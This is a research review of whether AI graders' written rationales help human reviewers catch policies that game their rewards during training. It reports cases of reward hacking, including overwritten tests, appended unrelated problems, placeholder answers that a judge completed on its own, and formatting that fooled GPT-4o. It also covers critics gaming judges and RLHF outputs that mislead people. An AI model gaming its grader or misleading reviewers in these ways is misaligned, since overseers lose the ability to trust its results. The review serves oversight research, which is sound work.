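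Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In 98 cases, the AI was wrong and the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students were right in 33 of these cases after seeing the AI's answer, and in 33 after seeing the explanation. The sample was small and some explanations were heatmaps, but the results don't suggest that explanations helped students who had been misled by the AI's answer.

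Students who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. They adopted the AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 36% at the highest. Forming an opinion first may therefore protect reviewers who know the subject but do little for those who are only guessing. It can also make people stick with a wrong answer when the grader is right. Reviewers also have to examine the output properly before reading the rationale, which takes up most of the time that rationales are meant to save. Developers could limit this extra work by asking for independent judgments on a random sample of outputs and showing reviewers the grader's verdict first on the rest.

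Dietz instead proposes that people read some outputs without knowing which system produced them, highlight what matters and turn it into short criteria, including things a good answer should avoid. A language model then checks every output against those criteria and quotes the passages that match. For the coding task, a reviewer who noticed one overwritten test function could add "redefines the test function" to the list of things to avoid, and the model would look for it in the other programs, which could reveal a pattern.

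Dietz built a prototype but didn't test whether people using it catch more errors. The approach also depends on someone noticing the exploit, or at least something odd about it, in the outputs they read at the start. And a model still does the matching, so a policy in training could learn to appear to meet the human criteria without meeting them, as the policies in the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues did. Reviewers could use the quoted passages to check for this if they read them before looking at the score.

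## Does arguing both sides help?

Reviewers who see a grader's verdict first tend to anchor on it. One remedy is to have the grader write a critique of the output as well as a justification of its score. This doesn't require reviewers to judge every output before seeing the verdict.

The argument for presenting both sides comes from research on confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for, favor and remember information that fits what they already believe. A reviewer who knows that the grader is usually right may look for reasons to agree with its score. Psychologists have found that explicitly considering the opposite possibility can reduce this bias. A written case against the score supplies some of the opposing reasons, and if it names a specific fault, the reviewer can check for it.

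A model that has to argue against an output will raise objections even when the output is good. If its objections to honest and gamed outputs sound equally strong, reviewers will flag more of both. Their tendency to accept outputs (c) would fall, but their ability to tell gamed outputs from honest ones (d′) would stay the same. Developers could get that effect more easily by telling reviewers to be stricter.

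### Exam answers with five kinds of support

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested both possibilities with problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

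Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's reasoning trace (the text it generated on the way to its answer), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the pooled acceptance rates, and a hit is again a rejected wrong answer.

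| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

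Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace were just as accurate, and their d′ was slightly higher. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation, although the researchers say this was true only of the two-sided form.

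The trace and the one-sided argument shifted c, making people readier to accept any answer, while the two-sided explanation left c almost the same as with no explanation. The two-sided explanation therefore did more than add doubt compared with showing the answer alone, but most of its difference from the trace was added doubt. If these rates held for 1,000 outputs of which 100 were gamed, reviewers with both arguments would catch 53 gamed outputs and wrongly flag 291 honest ones, while reviewers with the trace would catch 46 and wrongly flag 225.

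All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, and the gain in d′ from showing people both arguments instead of no explanation is only about one and a half standard errors. In the paper's regression, people with both arguments were significantly more accurate than people with no explanation (p = 0.032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people with the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). But the paper's simpler comparisons of the same groups give confidence intervals that include zero.

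Opposing arguments may also lower the accuracy of people who don't need them. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time when they saw only R1's answer and 61.5% of the time when they also saw both arguments. The second figure could come from as few as 13 responses, so this is weak evidence. Among participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was higher with both arguments (64.0%) than with only R1's answer (47.4%).

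The paper prints one of the two-sided explanations, for a correct answer to a calculus problem. The case against the answer is that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or might get −1 for an integral that equals 1 and so choose a different option. It includes no mistake in the answer itself, because there is none. A careful reader could take the lack of a specific objection as a good sign, but this is safe only if the model would have found a real mistake.

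### Reading both arguments and then questioning the model

In a paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of two possible answers, then questioned GPT-3.5. Before questioning it, half of them read a model-written argument for each answer. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

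Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time after the conversation, compared with 69% for the others. The preregistered test found no significant benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answers.

The arguments made people less deferential to the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds participants gave the model's answer by about 5 without the arguments and about 3 with them. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), without a comparable loss on the others. If both groups were equally accurate on the other questions, the overall gap of four points implies a gap of about 16 points on the questions the model got wrong.

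This is encouraging for catching gamed outputs, since those are cases where the grader is wrong. But the analysis was unplanned, and a direct test of whether the arguments helped people respond differently to right and wrong answers found no significant effect. The model also changed its answer in some conversations. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong, and in 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer when they asked. A grader that a policy has learned to fool might be less likely to correct itself.

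Calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities matched how often they were right, was worse with both arguments. The Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues think the group without the arguments scored better because it deferred confidently to a model that was usually right.

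### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Reviewers could also look for opposing evidence themselves. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes online per question. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words for "cry" that distinguished the options.

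These suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. On questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, domain experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a nonexpert in a useful direction. A model that can't identify its own errors may also be bad at suggesting what people should check.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. Someone reviewing the program with the overwritten tests could likewise grow more confident after confirming that its structure is clear and that the log shows no failures, though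 neither is evidence that the program works.

Confirmation bias probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants moved more toward right answers than toward wrong ones, so their research gave them some useful information. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. If seeing the answer first had badly distorted people's research, this group might have done better. Two of the ten outperformed all 106 people in the main study, but two others were among the worst performers. Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

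### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues had expected better results because of an earlier success. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question an unreliable chatbot while answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, people were right 57.2% of the time alone and 75.4% with the chatbot, whose best result alone was 65.6%. With its help, people also beat the chatbot on questions about long stories they had only five minutes to read, by 76.8% to 66.9%.

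Some participants had the chatbot assess each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. This is an informal way of getting a model to argue more than one side, and the participants believed it helped. However, the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually high scorer from each, and participants learned the correct answer after every question.

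Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants sent more messages on MMLU questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). The same pattern appeared in a replication. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose people knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among four options on the others, which would give their unaided score of 57%. The chatbot was right 57% of the time when asked directly, so if people had accepted its answer whenever they didn't know, they would have scored about 76%. This generously assumes that the chatbot did as well on the questions people couldn't answer as on the rest. Longer conversations may also simply reflect harder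 questions, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that people deferred.

On the story questions, the number of messages was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The same calculation predicts a score of 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants on this task often asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, so they may have been checking its answers rather than just accepting them. Deferring when unsure is sensible on exam questions, but it would be a poor way to catch gaming, because a reviewer would approve the gamed outputs that neither they nor the grader could detect.

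### Debates with human judges

Researchers have tested opposing arguments more extensively in debates, where two copies of a model defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. They usually compare debate with a single advisor assigned to argue for one answer, which is wrong about half the time by design.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The debaters and advisors were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one advisor.

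The single advisor did harm because judges found it persuasive even when it was wrong. The paper's breakdown implies that judges ended up agreeing with the advisor in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a wrong advisor contradicted them. Judges with mainstream beliefs went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an advisor, compared with 8.6% of debates.

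Debate also produced better calibration here, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335, whereas Recchia and colleagues found the reverse. The advisors' accuracy may explain the difference. Suppose one person always gives 80% probability to the AI's answer and another gives 60%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' study, their average squared errors are 0.19 and 0.21, so the more trusting person does slightly better. If the AI is right half the time, the errors are 0.34 and 0.26, and the more doubtful person does much better. Reading a case against the grader's score might therefore make calibration worse early in a training run and better once gaming is common.

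*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 50% after advice from a single advisor.

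The improvement looks large partly because the debate group started below chance. Its final accuracy was only 7.6 points better than guessing and about 9 points above the advisor group's. The groups seem to have had 92 and 80 people, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The debates probably corrected some false beliefs, but they didn't make people good judges of the claims.

Combining several readers' judgments looked more promising. When the researchers pooled people's votes after the debates, weighting each by its confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Discussion among the readers did not improve accuracy further. Across two of the experiments, individual judgments were 61.3% accurate overall, but 74.0% accurate when the reader's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could have several reviewers read both arguments independently, then examine the outputs on which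 the reviewers disagree or feel unsure.

Earlier debate experiments suggest that opposing arguments help most when they bring in facts the judge doesn't have. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single advisor when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 study found a benefit with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, whereas stronger single advisors made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

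In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, although the sample was small. This may help explain why quoted evidence without a verdict improved accuracy in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, while two opposing write-ups didn't. A reviewer can usually see the whole output, but in a program of several thousand lines, an objection that cites a specific line can still give the reviewer a fact they might never have found.

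### A case against from a grader that was fooled

In these debates, one side always defended the truth, and nobody had trained a policy to hide it from that side. A grader that gave a gamed output a 9 may have missed the exploit. If so, when asked to argue against the output, it would have to object to something else.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a judge accepted an invented platform rule. Suppose that judge also had to argue against the policy's refusal. It might criticize the policy for offering too little alternative help, without questioning the rule. The reviewer would then have two rationales that argue for different scores but rely on the same false claim. This could be worse than a single favorable rationale, because people tend to treat agreement between an AI's verdicts as evidence that they are right, and may be especially likely to trust a claim that neither side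 disputes.

A second model may make the same mistakes as the grader. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best small AI judges make mostly the same mistakes. The best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and no debate among judges did better than the strongest judge in it. Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A grader that criticizes its own verdict doesn't meet that condition, unless writing the critique leads it to examine the output more closely.

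Training a critic to find faults may work better. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the policy's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution. The policy soon learned to game the judge, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same policy model also acted as a critic, which saw each solution and earned more when the judge rejected it. Both the judge and the policy stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the ordinary version and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

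This is the best evidence that a case against an output can withstand training pressure, since the critic improves along with the policy. But the judge was an AI, and the critic also learned to game it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another team in which the critic fooled the judge with spurious criticism. A human reviewer would need to check such a critic's objections as carefully as the grader's praise.

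The critic's instructions could make this checking easier. Kenton and colleagues tried two versions, one asking for the strongest evidence against every solution and one asking the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to faults that matter. A grader given the second version could report that it found no specific fault, which would spare reviewers from reading invented objections to honest work. When it did object, it could name the line or sentence at issue. A report of no specific fault would still be weak evidence that an output is honest, because a fooled grader would write the same thing about a gamed one.

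## How gaming has been discovered in training runs, and what reviewers have missed

Developers who describe catching a policy gaming its grader usually say that a score looked odd or that someone read the outputs. They don't credit a grader's rationale with the discovery in any of the three accidental cases below. This is limited evidence against rationales, because one of the graders could not write any, and it is unclear from the other two accounts whether anyone was routinely reading them. Developers also can't report the runs in which they never noticed the gaming.

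### A jump in one run out of sixteen

Su (2026, *When the Judge Gets Played*) trained four small language models on four mixtures of rewards each, for a total of 16 runs. In some of these runs, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to factual questions with reference answers and marked them correct or incorrect. Su also tested each policy on SimpleQA, questions that none of them had trained on, again with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 training steps, one policy's score on this test jumped from around 5% to around 95%. The other 15 runs looked normal.

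Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. About 40 of the 47 accepted answers contained neither, so most of the accepted answers were wrong. Su doesn't explain why the score on this sample was so far below the 95% on the training curve.

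The policy had learned to write longer answers with headers, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". GPT-4o graded consistently, giving 95–97% of the answers the same grade in all five repeat gradings. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the original model's answers, the share it accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Some of this gain may have come from correct facts that GPT-4o added while reformatting. A stronger model's reformatting raised the share to 20.0%. Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference.

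The judge could write at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), so it gave no rationale. With more room, it would have had to explain why a response matched a reference answer that the response didn't contain, and a reviewer could have refuted that in seconds. But the reviewer could have found the same error without a rationale by comparing the response with the reference, as Su's check did for the whole sample at once. A rationale would have been more useful if it had mentioned the formatting.

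### A judge that did the policy's work

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. For each research question, a judge compared the model's idea with the abstract of a real paper that addressed the question, and gave a reward of 1 if the ideas matched. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0. When the researchers read samples that had earned a 1, they found placeholders such as "... your answer here ..." instead of ideas. The judge, which could see the abstract, had filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then found that this idea matched the abstract.

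Someone who read only the judge's reasoning would probably have seen a sensible research idea and a fair comparison with the paper, which is more reassuring than a bare score. Reading the output as well would have made it immediately clear that the policy hadn't written the idea. The reasoning also shows why an empty answer earned full marks, which the output alone can't show. The researchers presumably read some of the reasoning to work out what had happened, but they don't say whether it was part of the samples that first alerted them.

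They replaced the judge with a panel of three AI agents, two that debated each idea and one that decided. On 177 ideas labeled by experts, every idea the panel accepted was a real match, compared with 85% of those a single judge accepted. The panel accepted only 30% of the real matches, which the researchers considered an acceptable tradeoff. However, they had tried more than 50 judge prompts and tested their changes on this same set, so the perfect result may not hold for new exploits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

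### Full marks for a different problem

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained policies on mathematics problems with three kinds of grader. One gave only a final verdict, one also judged each step, and one wrote a rationale before judging each step. When the researchers did not restrict the answer format, the policies learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The graders gave these answers full marks.

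Rewards from the two graders that judged each step reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while the verdict-only grader wasn't exploited until about training step 400. Writing rationales didn't protect the grader from this exploit. Meanwhile, the policies' accuracy on separate tests fell to almost zero, and the researchers found the exploit by reading outputs.

In their example, the problem asks how many minutes a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer is 204. The policy answers 2.5, then appends a different problem, in which it multiplies a small matrix by −1/2, and earns a reward of 1.0. The paper doesn't include the grader's rationale for this answer. If the grader was assessing the appended problem, as the researchers believe, its rationale would have been about a matrix, and a reviewer who knew the question would almost certainly have noticed.

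Rationales would have helped much less with another exploit in the same study. When the reward depended partly on the share of steps that the grader marked correct, the policy split its solutions into more steps. It reached the right answer to one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. A grader could truthfully call nearly all of those steps correct. A reviewer could detect this exploit from the average number of steps per solution, but would see nothing wrong in a single rationale.

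### A planted bias with a known starting point

After an accidental case, it's hard to say when the gaming began, and so how much sooner someone could have caught it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to solve this problem. It adds a known bias to the reward:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

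J_unbiased is an ordinary AI judge's score against a rubric. A second judge checks for one chosen feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer, and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The weight α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers tried four features on two datasets, and gaming appeared in six of the eight runs.

They dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the feature had both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step. Gaming started as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

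The policies exploited a feature sooner if it had tended to accompany good answers early in training. On both datasets, they took longest to exploit self-praise, which had tended to accompany worse answers. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that policies may first exploit features that a rationale can plausibly describe as merits.

The researchers then built an AI agent to find when the gaming began from the training logs. It saw the tasks, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured the change with code and narrowed down when it started. The best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from one run in which the gaming grew slowly. Two simpler monitors that examined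 each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the scores didn't help. All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without it.

The agent didn't see the judges' rationales, and CHERRL would be a poor test of them because it uses separate judges for quality and bias. The ordinary judge has no information about the bonus, so its rationale can't reveal it. The second judge checks only for the feature, so any rationale it gave would name that feature. In a real grader, the bias and the assessment of quality are part of the same judgment, and the rationale may or may not mention the bias.

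### Outputs that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training can also make outputs better at fooling people. The researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward stands in for human approval, to questions about long stories and to programming problems. The trained policies became more convincing but not more correct, and human evaluators made more errors when judging their outputs.

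The researchers also trained policies that were rewarded only for correct answers. These policies gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the policies explained their answers, and evaluators who found an explanation unconvincing often answered that they were unsure. Approval apparently depended heavily on the explanation as well as the answer.

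Other researchers who wanted to build on this work later found serious problems in its code. They first noticed that the trained policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the policy lacked the information to answer about 88% of the questions, and it never gave the reward model the story. Under these conditions a policy can learn to argue plausibly even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

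The critics reran one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed most of the text again, accuracy was near chance, yet the gaming didn't return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or its prompts must have mattered too. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other experiments.

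The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They had not prompted the policies to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They also pointed out that popular training software often truncates text.

The critics have a strong case that these experiments are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading outputs. But they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their findings don't change the fact that the human evaluators made errors. Those errors suggest that reviewers can become less accurate when a policy trains on a reward that favors persuasive arguments.

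The evaluators read the policy's own arguments, not a grader's rationale. A grader without access to the story would have had little besides those arguments to base a rationale on, so it might well have repeated them. But a reviewer could have discovered that the grader didn't have the story by asking it to quote from it. The critics found the problem by noticing a pattern across many answers.

### Asking an independent grader about gaming

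Developers can also ask a second model directly whether an output is gamed. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built models to make predictions from data tables that contained planted shortcuts. In one task, the same entities (such as users) appeared in both the training and public test data, so an agent could look up a user's earlier results instead of learning a general pattern. Two AI judges examined 1,258 attempts and, on average, called 57.1% of them reward hacking.

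Prasad and colleagues measured how much code the judges cited as evidence in 409 attempts that both judges considered gamed and where at least one found the exploit directly in the code. The median was 8.7% of the program's non-blank lines, or about 17 lines in a 200-line program, which could save a reviewer a lot of reading. Evidence from the agents' actions was more spread out, covering a median of 31.2% of the recorded interaction, and 52.3% in a task where the data contained no pattern to learn.

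The researchers warn that these figures describe how concentrated the judges' evidence was, not how likely a person would be to detect the exploit. The judges' instructions also named the shortcut in each task, and the judges could see how badly each solution did on hidden test data. A grader facing an exploit that nobody has thought of has neither advantage, and its citations could direct the reviewer to harmless lines.

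The agents' own writing might also have alerted a reader. In 59% of the 681 attempts that both judges considered gamed, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its own method, according to another AI model that read the text. Only 17% explicitly questioned whether the method was valid, and many more presented the shortcut as a success. Nobody had trained these agents against the judges, so a policy in a long training run might disclose less.

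In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether independent graders could distinguish gaming from honest failure. An agent had to process a set of orders, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could inflate this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. Kezendirane also scripted an exploit that the graders' instructions didn't mention, in which the agent added and completed orders that nobody had asked for. The table shows results for graders that saw the full log of actions and for a simple program that checked for the two known exploits.

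| Grader | Known exploits flagged | Honest failures flagged | Unfamiliar exploit flagged | Similar honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11 of 14 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Program with two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Gemini, the more capable model, was better at separating known exploits from honest failures but missed the unfamiliar exploit every time. A keyword search found that all 25 of its explanations mentioned the extra orders, but Gemini didn't call them manipulation, even though its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. A reviewer who read only the verdicts would have missed every case, but the explanations could have led them to ask what the extra orders did to the score. This is probably the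 clearest example in this section of a rationale containing the information a reviewer needs.

Llama had the opposite problem. It flagged every case of the unfamiliar exploit, but all 25 explanations falsely stated that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who checked this claim would find it false and might dismiss a correct alarm, the risk that Fok and Weld described. No human reviewers took part, and all 25 cases came from one script, so it's unclear how often either problem would arise elsewhere.

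### Reading one rationale or searching thousands

Reviewers can check a rationale's claims by comparing them closely with the output. They can also search thousands of rationales to see what has changed during training, but that search can't establish whether any of them is true.

Suppose the phrase "the run reports no failures" appears in 2% of rationales early in a run and 12% later. A reviewer who reads 20 from each period would expect to see it at most once in the early batch and two or three times in the late one, a difference that could easily be chance. By searching 1,000 from each period, the reviewer would find it about 20 times and then about 120 times, a difference of roughly nine standard errors. The increase might only mean that the policy got better at programming, so the reviewer would still need to open some of those programs and run the original tests.

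*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a repeated phrase of this kind, but in the evaluated agent's explanations rather than the judge's. A system that automatically rewrote the agent's instructions found that the judge favored certain keywords, then made the agent begin every explanation with the same passage full of them. Someone reading a single explanation might take the passage for an ordinary introduction, but a search across all of them would show the repetition.

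Wong and colleagues searched automatically across all their training runs for features of outputs that accompanied their judge's mistakes. One was a line of code that prints "All tests passed!". Its correlation with the judge's accuracy on gamed answers was only −0.035, far too weak to serve as a warning sign on its own. It takes about 3,000 examples to distinguish a correlation that small from zero, so nobody would find it by reading a handful of programs. The search worked because the researchers already knew which verdicts were wrong. A developer who doesn't know which verdicts are wrong could still compare early rationales with late ones.

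With a list of the phrases that have become much more common, reviewers also don't have to guess the exploit in advance, which the uninformed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' user study found difficult. However, none of these studies tested whether people who search rationales this way catch more gaming.

Whether a search would work probably depends on how the grader explains its mistakes. The invented platform rule in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would be a good target, because a judge that accepted it would probably keep citing rules. The appended mathematics problems might not produce a common phrase, but a program could look for rationales that share few words with the question. GPT-4o never mentioned the date labels, so a search for them would find nothing. The research-idea exploit would be harder still to catch, because the judge would describe a different and relevant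 idea each time. The search would have to compare each rationale with its output and look for detailed ideas credited to a policy that had written almost nothing.
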